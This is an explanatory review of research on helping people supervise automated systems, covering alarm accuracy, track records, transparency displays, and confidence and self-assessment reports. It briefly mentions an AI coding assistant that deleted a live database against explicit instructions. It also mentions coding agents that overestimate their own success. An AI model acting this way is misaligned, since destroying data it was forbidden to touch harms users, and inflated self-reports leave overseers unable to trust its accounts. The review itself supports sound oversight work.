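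A broken alarm that never sounds is right in 99% of all hours, so this alarm's 95% is less impressive than it seems. The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how common faults are, even if the device doesn't change.

| Hours with a fault | Overall accuracy | Alarms that are real | Silent hours with a missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 95% | 16% | 0.05% |
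| 10% | 95% | 68% | 0.6% |

A supervisor who ignores most alarms in the middle row may be right to do so. If the supervisor loses 1 point for each check and 100 for each unattended fault, every alarm is worth checking, because a check saves 16 points on average. If the loss for an unattended fault is only 5 points, a check saves 0.8 points on average, less than the 1 point it uses up, so the supervisor should ignore the alarm unless there is some other sign of trouble.

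Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. False alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance by making people check more during silence. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them monitor a system. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms weakened both and harmed overall performance more than misses did.

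False alarms are also much easier to learn about from experience than missed faults. In 100 hours with the alarm in the middle row, a supervisor would hear about five false alarms and one real one, and would have only about a 5% chance of encountering a missed fault. However, people seem to care more about missed faults when they judge a system on paper. Yin and colleagues cite a survey by Kay and colleagues in which people judging hypothetical classifiers generally gave more weight to recall, the share of real cases detected, than to precision, the share of alarms that are real. A buyer could therefore choose a sensitive alarm from its specifications, and the people who work with it could end up ignoring it.

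Accuracy also gives every failure the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In a table of success rates, that deletion would count the same as a badly formatted answer. Their safety measure multiplies the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, where low severity is 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1. But an agent that commits low-severity violations in 8% of tasks and one that commits high-severity violations in 2% both get a risk of 0.02, so a supervisor needs to see the rate of high-severity violations separately. Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

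### Saying where a system is strong and weak

A breakdown by type of case can be more useful than a single rate. Suppose a truck has succeeded on 97 of 100 trips on flat roads and 12 of 20 in the mountains. Its overall rate of 91% is above the threshold of 88.6%, so a supervisor who saw only that figure would send it anywhere. The breakdown shows that it should stay out of the mountains. The mountain record is short, but the 95% interval for its success rate there, 39% to 78%, is entirely below the threshold.

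Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this kind of disclosure with 272 participants, who judged from personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Four groups of participants had help from a model that was right in 80% of cases. The researchers trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict when the model would be wrong. The tree sorted similar cases into categories, and one group of participants saw the model's accuracy for the relevant category beside each prediction.

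| Information shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| No help from the model | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the model is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, and the model's accuracy overall and for similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help, and they also scored slightly higher than the model's own 80%. Seeing only the 80% figure made people follow the model more often, but by a similar amount whether the model was right or wrong, so the figure did little to help them choose when to follow it.

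The model was wrong in 8 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose these eight so that the accuracy and confidence figures shown to some participants were low in four, which was a useful warning, and misleadingly high in the other four. Compared with people who saw only predictions, those who saw accuracy for similar cases had 45% lower odds of following the model in the four cases with low figures, and 88% higher odds in the four with misleadingly high ones. Confidence figures had much the same effect. Behzad and colleagues suggest that accuracy for similar cases calibrated trust slightly better than confidence did, but the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. People evidently used whichever figure they had, so its value depended on how often it was right. The decision tree predicted the model's errors with only 66% accuracy, on data where guessing would have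 achieved 50%.

### After an update or a change of setting

A track record describes one version of a system doing particular work. After a software update, the old record is evidence about a related system, and the supervisor has to decide how much weight to give it. Suppose a truck succeeded on 190 of 200 trips before an update and on 7 of the first 10 afterwards. The combined success rate is 94%, well above the 88.6% threshold. If the supervisor gives the old record the weight of only 20 trips, the combined rate is 26 out of 30, or 87%, and the truck should stay in the depot. The lower figure is more believable here, because a truck that still succeeded 95% of the time would fail three or more times in ten trips only about 1% of the time.

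An update that makes a machine more reliable overall can still make the results worse. For example, a truck might fail on every mountain trip, which is 10% of its trips, and on no others. Its supervisor knows this and takes over on every mountain trip, so all the deliveries succeed. An update then fixes the mountain problem but makes the truck fail at certain roundabouts, which affect 5% of trips. The truck's own success rate rises from 90% to 95%, but if the supervisor continues to watch only the mountain trips, 5% of deliveries will fail. For the supervisor to learn of this from the release notes, they would need to list the kinds of trip on which performance got worse, as well as the new average.

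A track record can mislead after a change of setting, even when the software stays the same. Moving the alarm from a site with faults in 10% of hours to one with faults in 1% reduces the share of alarms that are real from 68% to 16%. The setting can also change gradually, because supervisors tend to give harder jobs to a system that has done well on easy ones. People revise their beliefs slowly and carry them over between tasks, so a display that starts a new count after each update or change of work would help them notice the change. It could show the old record beside the new one, with the version and conditions that each covers.

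The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system was in testing and which metrics they used. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. The Act doesn't prescribe one metric for all systems, so users may still have to ask for separate rates of misses and false alarms. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

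## Experiments with projected outcomes shown before a plan is approved

A supervisor approving a new plan needs to know how it is likely to turn out, as well as how the system has performed in the past. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida ran many of the early experiments on showing supervisors projected outcomes, using displays based on the three-level model by Chen and colleagues.

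### The transparency model and its levels

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model builds on the three steps of a person's situation awareness, which are noticing the relevant things, understanding what they mean together and anticipating what will happen next. It applies these steps to an autonomous system as three levels, which are the system's current actions and plans, its reasoning, and its projected outcomes. The original model counts uncertainty as part of the projections, but some later experiments add it separately.

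In the experiments, each fuller display usually kept everything from the simpler ones, so the results don't show what a projection achieves on its own. Bhaskara, who reviewed five of these studies in 2017, noted that nobody had tested showing supervisors in a hurry a plan and its projected outcome without the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues judge a display by how often people using it accept correct recommendations (proper use) and override wrong ones (correct rejection). A good display should lead to high rates of both. A display that only makes people more willing to accept recommendations would raise proper use but lower correct rejection.

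### Choosing between two plans

Two experiments contributed to IMPACT, a US Defense Department project on managing groups of unmanned vehicles. In both, students directed two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. For each mission, a planning program recommended Plan A and gave Plan B as a backup. Plan A was the right choice in five out of eight missions. In the other three, the program lacked information that the student had, such as a change in the commander's wishes.

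In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) gave each participant eight missions with each of three displays. The proper use and correct rejection rates below come from Bhaskara's review. The last two columns combine these rates, weighted by the five missions in which Plan A was right and the three in which it was wrong.

| Display | Proper use | Correct rejection | Plan A accepted | Correct choices |
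|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasoning, and projections with uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 63% | 86% |

Students who saw only the basic plan did little better than someone who always accepted Plan A, who would be right 62.5% of the time. With every display, students accepted Plan A about as often as they should have, but the fuller displays helped them accept it on the right occasions. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the fuller displays reduced discrimination loss. Advising students to trust the program more, or to trust it less, would not have reduced it.

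Adding the reasoning raised the rates of both proper use and correct rejection. Adding projections and uncertainty significantly increased correct rejection but made no significant difference to proper use. Because projections and uncertainty appeared together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, describe a follow-up with 53 students that added projections and uncertainty in separate steps. The simplest display showed the plan and the reasoning behind it, such as that one aircraft was the fastest available. The next added projections, such as which vehicle would probably arrive first. The fullest also listed missing information and the assumptions used in its place. In one mission, the program had no information about how long a search would take, so its plan was based on the assumption that the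 missing man would be found quickly.

Such a statement can help a supervisor connect the plan with outside information. Suppose a message reports that the man was last seen far from the search area. If the supervisor knows that the plan assumes a quick search, they can see why the message matters and might choose a vehicle that can search for longer.

Students who saw projections and uncertainty along with the plan and reasoning had significantly higher rates of proper use and correct rejection than those who saw only the plan and reasoning. However, Stowers and colleagues report no significant gain from adding uncertainty to a display that already included projections. The evidence therefore supports showing projections and uncertainty together but does not establish that the uncertainty statements improved decisions by themselves.

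The fullest display also took longer to use than the display with reasoning alone, although Mercado and colleagues found no such delay. Neither experiment found a significant rise in the workload people reported. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, likewise report better decisions and longer response times without a significant increase in perceived workload. A few extra seconds could matter a great deal in urgent decisions, such as when two aircraft are on a collision course, but they matter little when planning for a truck that leaves in an hour.

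These experiments presented uncertainty in sentences and graphics. Stowers and colleagues point out that a percentage, such as "80% probable", might have had quite different effects. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the information supporting the recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The results therefore don't show how people would respond to forecasts like those of the coding agents that overestimated their own success.

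### Other tasks and different results

Projections also helped people keep track of a simulated robot that carried supplies for a group of soldiers. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) compared four displays, ranging from basic information to projections with uncertainty. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot. The simulation paused at intervals, and they answered questions about what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next.

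*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports that people who saw projections understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better than those who saw only its status and reasoning. The differences were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in understanding. Showing uncertainty as well did not further improve understanding or prediction.

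An earlier experiment with the same kind of robot found no significant differences in situation awareness. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 students into three groups, each with a different display. With about 15 people per group, the experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation, so this result is weak evidence against projections. Selkowitz and colleagues had each person use all four displays, which makes differences easier to detect.

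Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied complacency, the tendency to approve a machine's suggestions without enough checking. Participants guided a convoy while a program recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, and a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw both the reason and when the program had received the information, such as an hour earlier.

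When participants had no information about the proposed new route, those who saw only the reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than either of the other groups. Adding the time of the report removed most of the benefit. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret without knowing how long fog usually lasts there. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the reasons gave no clear overall benefit, but people who had described themselves as less prone to complacency performed better with them than the others did.

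The group that made the fewest wrong acceptances in the first experiment also reported the lowest trust and gave its display the lowest usability ratings. A design team that chose among the three displays by user preference could therefore have rejected the one with the fewest wrong acceptances.

Projections did not always help. In a 2015 experiment by Wright's team, which Bhaskara reviews, people planned a route for soldiers accompanied by a robot. Those who saw how each route would affect the remaining resources used more fuel than those who saw only the reasoning. This is limited evidence that the projections did harm, because battery use did not differ between the groups, and neither did total resource use in an earlier version of the task without the robot.

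### Testing the explanations

Bhaskara's review found inconsistent results for trust and usability. Only one of the five studies it covered, by Selkowitz and colleagues, measured situation awareness. The table shows what changed when researchers added the last item to each display.

| Experiment | Last item added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Projections with uncertainty, such as the unknown effect of fog on speed | More correct rejections; highest trust; usability similar to the display with reasoning |
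| Selkowitz and colleagues | Uncertainty, drawn with faded blocks and halos | No significant change in awareness or trust |
| Stowers and colleagues | Uncertainty, with the assumptions behind the plan | No significant gain in decisions reported; lowest usability |
| Wright and colleagues | Time at which the program received its information | More wrong acceptances; higher trust |

Some of the disagreement comes from treating small differences as real effects. Bhaskara writes in a summary that trust fell when Selkowitz and colleagues added uncertainty, but the decline was not statistically significant. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) more carefully report that adding uncertainty did not increase trust further.

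Another explanation is that the fuller displays overwhelmed people. This could explain the convoy result and the longer response times in the experiment by Stowers and colleagues, but people in that experiment made the best decisions with the fullest display. Workload ratings don't support it either. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, found no differences in workload or perceived usability.

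Workload ratings may miss some of the effort, however, so designers can't assume that extra information adds none just because users don't report feeling busier. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that psychophysical measures were inconsistent with the overall score from the standard workload questionnaire, and that the ambiguous time information increased effort. The 2018 review also cites a study by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved target identification but increased workload and slowed decisions.

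The content of the displays explains the conflicts better. The convoy display added the age of a report, which isn't a statement of the program's uncertainty. Stowers and colleagues described the assumptions behind a plan, while Selkowitz and colleagues used faded blocks to show that a robot might need more resources than expected. People could learn very different things from these displays, although all of them have been called "high transparency".

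Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. This offers some support for describing what is likely to happen as well as recommending an action, although the study did not test a success probability.

The tasks also differed in whether people could use information about uncertainty. In the IMPACT experiments, people could choose another plan and had information that the program lacked, while people monitoring the supply robot had no alternative to choose. An uncertain forecast could have helped them if the robot had needed permission to continue, but the experiment did not test this.

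The usability results of the two experiments only partly conflict. Mercado and colleagues found that their fullest display was more usable than the basic one, but they did not test a display that showed projections without uncertainty. Stowers and colleagues did, and people rated it the most usable. Projections may make a display easier to use, while uncertainty may make it somewhat harder. This would not explain why the fullest display was rated lower than the one with reasoning in the experiment by Stowers and colleagues, but not in the one by Mercado and colleagues. That difference may be due to the interfaces' different layouts.

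A clearer display should lower trust in an unreliable system, so higher trust is not necessarily a success in these experiments. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people trusted the program's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, although Plan A was equally reliable with both. The increase could be reasonable if people had come to trust the program to reveal its limits, but it would be harmful if they had come to believe its plans were better.

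### Deciding whether to send a truck

The truck experiment that McGinley and Ahmed describe tested a machine's forecast of its own success in a simpler setting. The 255 paid online volunteers chose whether to send the truck on each of 30 tasks, and they could not take over the driving.

One group saw no self-assessment. The others saw the outcome assessment (how well the plan was likely to turn out), the solver quality score (how good the planning software was) or both, shown as points on a simple rating scale.

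The strong effect on the delivery score and the weaker one on trust appeared whether people saw one kind of report or both. The reports had a negligible effect on decision time, though the researchers had also expected them to speed up decisions. McGinley and Ahmed don't say how many points people gained, so readers can't compare the benefit with the effort of building the self-assessment.

If half of the 30 deliveries would succeed, sending the truck every time would earn 0 points. A supervisor with a perfect forecast would send the truck only for the 15 deliveries that would succeed and earn 15 − 15 × 0.25, or 11.25 points. With forecasts as good as System A's, which gave half the missions an 80% chance of success and the other half 20%, following the threshold rule would earn 5.25 points on average. The delivery score therefore measures whether people use a report.

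The experiment compared this kind of self-assessment with no report at all, so it can't show that this kind is the best. A plain success probability from the same simulations might have worked as well or better. The experiment also doesn't show how much detail people need. McGinley and Ahmed proposed a follow-up with a lunar rover in which users could open the distribution of results behind the rating, and the program would record which details they looked at.

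### Sharing control of a robot

Supervisors can often do more than accept or decline a plan. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed had 155 online volunteers guide a simulated robot across a map to a goal. Participants could let the robot drive itself, take over at any time, or abort the task. Debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself, and hitting a crater ended the task in failure.

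Every participant did some tasks without a self-assessment. For the other tasks, some participants received informed reports, which came from simulations of the robot's plan, and the rest received randomly chosen ones. The reports appeared above the map and used the five confidence labels described earlier. The researchers also varied how well the robot drove, without telling participants which version they had.

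Tasks with informed reports failed significantly less often than tasks without reports. People also aborted more tasks when they saw a report. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the reports indicated how difficult the task was.

These counts alone don't show whether more aborts were better. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 if they failed, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for every move they made themselves. If we ignore the deduction for manual moves, aborting a task that would have failed saves 2 points, while aborting one that would have succeeded loses 3. Extra aborts therefore raise the average score only if more than 60% of those tasks would have failed.

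The effect also appears smaller than the paper suggests. Conlon and colleagues call it moderate and report a value of 0.22 for Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1. But their test statistic of 19.8 and sample of 904 tasks give √(19.8/904), or about 0.15, which researchers usually consider small. The test also treats every task as independent, although each person completed about eight. If some people were consistently more careful than others, the data contain less information than 904 independent tasks would.

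The researchers did not include random reports in this test. Comparing them with informed reports would have helped show whether people benefited from the information in the informed reports or only from being reminded that the robot could fail. Any warning, even one unrelated to the actual risk, might make people more cautious and lead them to abort more often.

For participants whose robot drove badly, the robot followed its plan only half the time and otherwise chose an action at random. The study describes the self-assessment as a simulation of the plan and does not mention these random actions. If the simulations left them out, even an "informed" report overstated how well the robot would drive.

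Reported trust hardly changed. People rated the robot slightly more capable and reliable when it gave informed reports, but neither difference was statistically significant. Better driving had a far larger effect, raising both ratings by about one standard deviation. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the trust questionnaire may have led people to judge the robot's driving rather than its ability to assess itself. As in the truck experiment, the reports affected what people did more clearly than the trust they expressed.

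### Students, online volunteers and trained operators

Experiments with students and online volunteers can show whether people without special training understand a display and act on it. Random assignment allows a fair comparison of displays, even if the participants don't resemble professional operators. The truck study quizzed participants beforehand to check that they understood the task. For a delivery service that plans to let ordinary office staff supervise its trucks, such volunteers may be quite similar to the eventual users.

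The size of the benefit for trained operators is much harder to predict. They may already know when a robot is likely to fail, so a report would add less. But they may also be able to use information that confuses a beginner. For example, an experienced convoy commander could know whether fog reported an hour ago is likely to have cleared. The second convoy experiment supports the idea that a display's value depends on what people already know, because the effects changed when participants had information about both routes.

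Training could also reduce the time needed to read a fuller display, and so shorten the delay that Stowers and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people familiar with a type of design interpreted it much more efficiently than beginners. Alternatively, operators might stop reading uncertainty statements that are usually irrelevant, and a short experiment would be unlikely to detect this.

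Researchers can test people who do the work professionally, though the samples tend to be small. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Professionals can judge whether a simulated task leaves out something important, which students usually can't.

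The frequency of errors in the experiments also makes the results hard to apply to working systems. In the IMPACT experiments, the program's first choice was wrong in three of eight missions, and participants had the information they needed to notice the errors. Suppose a working system is wrong in only one of 20 missions, and its supervisors still accept 89% of the correct plans and reject 81% of the wrong ones. They would choose correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 95% if they accepted every plan.

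The supervisors might still be worth having if some mistakes are more serious than others. If approving a wrong plan loses 20 points and rejecting a correct one loses 1, approving every plan loses an average of 1 point per mission, while the supervisors lose about 0.3. But these acceptance rates would probably change. People who almost always see correct recommendations may stop checking them, and eight missions with each display are too few to show whether a projected outcome would keep a supervisor alert after hundreds of successful missions.

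## Experiments with confidence shown while the system is working

A plan can start to fail long after the supervisor has approved it. Suppose a truck succeeds on 98% of its trips in clear weather and 58% in fog, and fog forms after departure on one trip in five. Its overall success rate is 90%, which is wrong for both kinds of weather. If a successful trip gains 1 point, a failed trip loses 10, and calling the truck back loses 0.5, the supervisor should let it continue only while its chance of success is above 86.4%. A supervisor who knows only the overall rate never calls the truck back and loses an average of 0.1 points per trip. If the display shows the fog in time, the supervisor can recall the truck on foggy trips and gain an average of 0.52 points per trip.

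### An icing aid for pilots

Ice can make an aircraft stall, and a decision aid can help pilots detect the ice and respond. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches, some with such an aid and some without. Accurate information from the aid helped pilots handle the ice, but when the aid was wrong, its users did worse than pilots who had no aid, especially if the display gave commands instead of describing the aircraft's status.

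Pilots need to know when to doubt a decision aid. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had two groups of 15 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a motion simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw its confidence, updated throughout the flight. The display showed both the current confidence level and how it had changed over time, according to Taylor (2022) in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*.

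Pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This suggests that the display helped them after their first decision about whether to follow the aid as well as during it, since a pilot who knows that a diagnosis is doubtful has a reason to try something else. The display combined the current confidence with its trend, so the experiment can't show whether pilots needed both.

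Other displays have brought no such benefit. One study compared several ways to present a decision aid's confidence, along with no confidence display, and found no difference in trust or performance. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar finding by Ingram and colleagues that showing an image classifier's confidence did not raise trust in it. Warmsley and colleagues suspect that the confidence figures, which came directly from the classifier's output probabilities, did not predict its errors well enough.

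In a 2009 experiment, people responded to changing confidence, but not always to their advantage. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether they contained a hidden target. An aid then stated 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that a target was present, and these figures matched the actual percentages of images with targets. The results below are for the clearer images. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

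| Aid's stated confidence | Images the students said had a target | Targetless images the students got wrong | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34% | 26% | 70% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% | 62% |
| 75% | 77% | 63% | 70% |

Spain and Bliss treat the rise in false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence. Some rise is reasonable, because an unclear image is more likely to contain a target when three out of four images do. But when the aid's confidence was 25% or 75%, the students would have done better to ignore the images and answer as the confidence suggested, which would have made them right 75% of the time. They followed the figure enough to make more false alarms but not enough to get its full benefit. However, the number of correct answers is the wrong measure if a false alarm means shooting at a friend.

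The aid's reputation also affected how often people reported a target. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was an advanced system and others that it was obsolete, although its advice was equally accurate for both groups. With blurrier images and 75% confidence, the first group reported a target in about 20 of 24 images and the second in about 18.

### Uncertainty displays in automated cars

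A driver who has handed control to an automated car may be reading or watching a film when the car needs help. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested whether showing the automation's uncertainty would correct the false belief that it never fails. Their display showed a schematic face with an uncertain expression in unclear situations. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, report that the display increased drivers' safety margin, measured as time to collision, the number of seconds before the car would hit something if it kept its current course and speed.

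Kunze and colleagues also describe a 2013 study in which Helldin and colleagues used seven bars to show the car's uncertainty. Drivers who saw the bars spent longer on other tasks and looked away from the road more, but took over faster when necessary. Less attention to the road can therefore be a good result if drivers look back when the risk rises.

In their own experiment, Kunze and colleagues used an animated heartbeat. The simulated car drove through four densities of fog, which can interfere with its sensors, while the 34 drivers searched for targets on a tablet. The displayed heart rate rose from 50 beats per minute when visibility was above about 1,000 metres to 140 when it was below about 90, and the screen turned red for half a second at each increase. Near the end of the 20-minute drive, the automation failed once and asked the driver to take over, with seven seconds left to avoid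 a collision.

Drivers with the heartbeat display adjusted their trust and gaze to the level of uncertainty. They were more aware of the situation before the failure and took over more safely. But their workload was significantly higher, and the display interfered with the search task. Helldin's drivers did not have these problems, perhaps because seven bars take less effort to read than a changing number, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

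A single failure is more realistic than a series of them, but it leaves only 34 events for comparing takeovers. The driver also has to work out what the heartbeat's rate means. A rate of 95 beats per minute corresponds to visibility of about 550 metres, but doesn't show how likely a takeover is in the next few minutes.

Designers can reduce the effort of monitoring. In his doctoral thesis, Kunze (2019) designed a display that drivers could notice without looking directly at it. They glanced at it less often than at the earlier visual display and reported less effort.

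A car can also show its uncertainty only when a takeover becomes likely. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested an alert that showed the car's uncertainty before the takeover request. (This is Lars Kunze, not the designer of the heartbeat display.) The 60 online participants rated scenarios with the early alert higher for notice time and preparedness, and said they better understood the reason for the request. The alert only modestly reduced the difficulty of switching from a distracting task. Ratings from an online simulation are weaker evidence than takeovers in a driving simulator, since a person can feel prepared and still react slowly.

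### Re-forecasting when something unexpected happens

Uncertainty was easy to produce in the fog experiments because the researchers controlled the visibility. A robot that forecasts its outcome by simulation must rerun the simulation to update the forecast, which can take longer than the supervisor can wait. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* presents a method that reruns the simulation only when the robot's measurements stop matching its model. The method builds on the outcome assessment in the five-factor framework and partly makes up for the missing measure of model quality.

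The method works in four steps.

1. Before the robot starts, the program simulates the task ten times. It reports the outcome assessment to the supervisor and stores the range of positions that the model predicts for each moment.
2. Once a second during the task, it compares the robot's measured position with the stored prediction for that moment and calculates a surprise index.
3. If the index is above a limit chosen by the designer, the old forecast stands.
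4. If the index falls below the limit, the program simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current position, including any obstacles the robot has detected. It then reports a new outcome assessment and replaces the stored predictions.

The surprise index is the total probability of all positions that were less likely, under the model, than the observed one. It runs from 0, for a complete surprise, to 1, for the most likely position. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will have travelled 10 metres, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 metre. At 9 metres, the index is 0.32, because there was a 32% chance of being at least that far from the prediction in either direction. At 8 metres, it is 0.046, which would trigger a new forecast if the limit were 0.05. The program calculates an index for each of the robot's three coordinates and uses the lowest.

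A robot that is 2 metres ahead of the prediction gets the same index as one that is 2 metres behind. A new forecast can therefore also show that the task is easier than expected and that the supervisor can leave the robot alone.

In the first simulated test, the robot crossed rough ground that halved its speed, or met a wall across its path. The index was significantly lower when the robot's model omitted the rough ground or the wall than when it included the rough ground. Tests of a real wheeled robot with sandbags and a cardboard box showed the same pattern. The researchers ran each condition 20 times in simulation and 20 times in the laboratory.

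A second simulated test put both obstacles on one route and compared seven limits. The robot never updated its first forecast at a limit of 0 and re-forecast almost constantly at a limit of 1. Higher limits brought the reported confidence closer to what a fresh forecast at every step would have given, but the robot spent a larger share of its time calculating. Each check of the index took about 0.003 seconds and each new forecast about 46 seconds.

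That delay is a serious problem for a robot with a 60-second time limit. The simulated test avoided it by counting only driving time. The test also defined an accurate forecast as one that agreed with a new forecast from the same simulator. It did not compare stated confidence with how often the robot succeeded.

The limit affects how late a warning comes. In the simulations, the researchers set a minimum spread for the predicted positions to keep small deviations from counting as surprises when the model is overconfident. With a standard deviation of 1 metre and a limit of 0.1, the robot has to be about 1.6 metres from its predicted position before the program reacts. If the robot should be moving at half a metre per second but has stopped, the gap takes more than three seconds to grow that large, and the new forecast takes another 46 seconds.

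### The demonstration with a supervisor

In ten live demonstrations, the robot had to reach its goal within 100 seconds, including calculation time. Someone placed a box in its path. The robot stopped and fell behind its predicted position, and the surprise index dropped below the limit of 0.05. After a new forecast, the display showed "very bad confidence". The supervisor took over, drove around the box and returned control. Another forecast then gave "very good confidence", and the supervisor let the robot finish by itself.

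The demonstrations show that the parts work together on a real robot and that the report can recover after a person has solved the problem, but not that the report helps supervisors. The supervisor was the study's first author, who knew how the method worked, and nobody did the same task without the report. The robot had also stopped with the obstacle in view of its camera, so a supervisor could have seen the need to intervene before the forecast was ready. A harder test would use a problem that the camera doesn't reveal, such as a battery draining too fast.

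The box also carried printed markers that the robot used to identify it. A robot that failed to recognise an obstacle would leave it out of the new simulation and could report good confidence while still stuck. The surprise index would soon fall again, leading to another long calculation and another misleading report. The researchers suggest that the supervisor could help by adding the missing information to the robot's model.

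### Continuous displays and selective cues

Even a correct confidence figure that is always visible may not change what people do. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), volunteers inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect a picture or inspect it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a thunderstorm, and an indicator always showed its current reliability. People who inspected the pictures themselves were right about 86% of the time during the storm.

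Four groups also received a cue when they seemed to be relying on the drone too much, while the fifth had only the indicator. The program gave the cue when a participant chose the drone even though manual inspection was more reliable, and had recently made the same choice.

| Cue | Manual inspections in good weather | Manual inspections in the storm | Correct results in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
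| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a cue, people hardly changed their behaviour in the storm. All four cued groups inspected significantly more pictures by hand than they had in good weather, but only the group that read "This choice might not be a good idea" inspected significantly more than the group without cues. This group also distinguished potholes from clear road better than the group without cues. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, although they are about what one would expect from the change in behaviour. Someone who inspects 63% of the pictures by hand with 86% accuracy, and leaves the rest to a drone that is right half the time, should get about 73% correct.

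Manual inspection took longer, which gave people a small reason to keep using the drone. But the researchers estimated that people had time to inspect 14 of the 16 checkpoints in the storm by hand and still finish, so time pressure doesn't explain why the group without cues inspected so few that way.

This result seems to conflict with the icing experiment, where a continuous display worked. The pilots were professionals who flew 28 approaches and could feel the aircraft respond. The drone users were online volunteers who never learned the correct answers, and 78 of the original 194 were excluded because they completed too few inspections. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the group without cues might have learned to use the indicator if the task had lasted longer.

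In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues describe evidence that people adjust their trust less and less as they gain experience with a machine of constant reliability. A supervisor who has watched a truck succeed for months could therefore react slowly when its displayed confidence drops.

Selective cues need more information than a continuous display does, because they depend on how reliable both the machine and the person are at that moment. In the drone experiment, the researchers controlled the drone's reliability and could predict the person's. If a working system overestimates its own reliability, as coding agents do during their tasks, it will give no cue when one is most needed. The experiment's written message also told people that their choice was doubtful, so they may have obeyed it without forming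 a better idea of the drone's reliability.

### Alarms with more than one level

A graded alarm, which Sorkin and colleagues studied in 1988, falls between a continuous display and a single alarm. It interrupts the supervisor but also indicates how likely the problem is. This could help with the alarm described earlier, which gives 95 real alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 hours. Suppose its designers can divide these alarms into "warnings", of which 70 are real and 45 false, and "cautions", of which 25 are real and 450 false.

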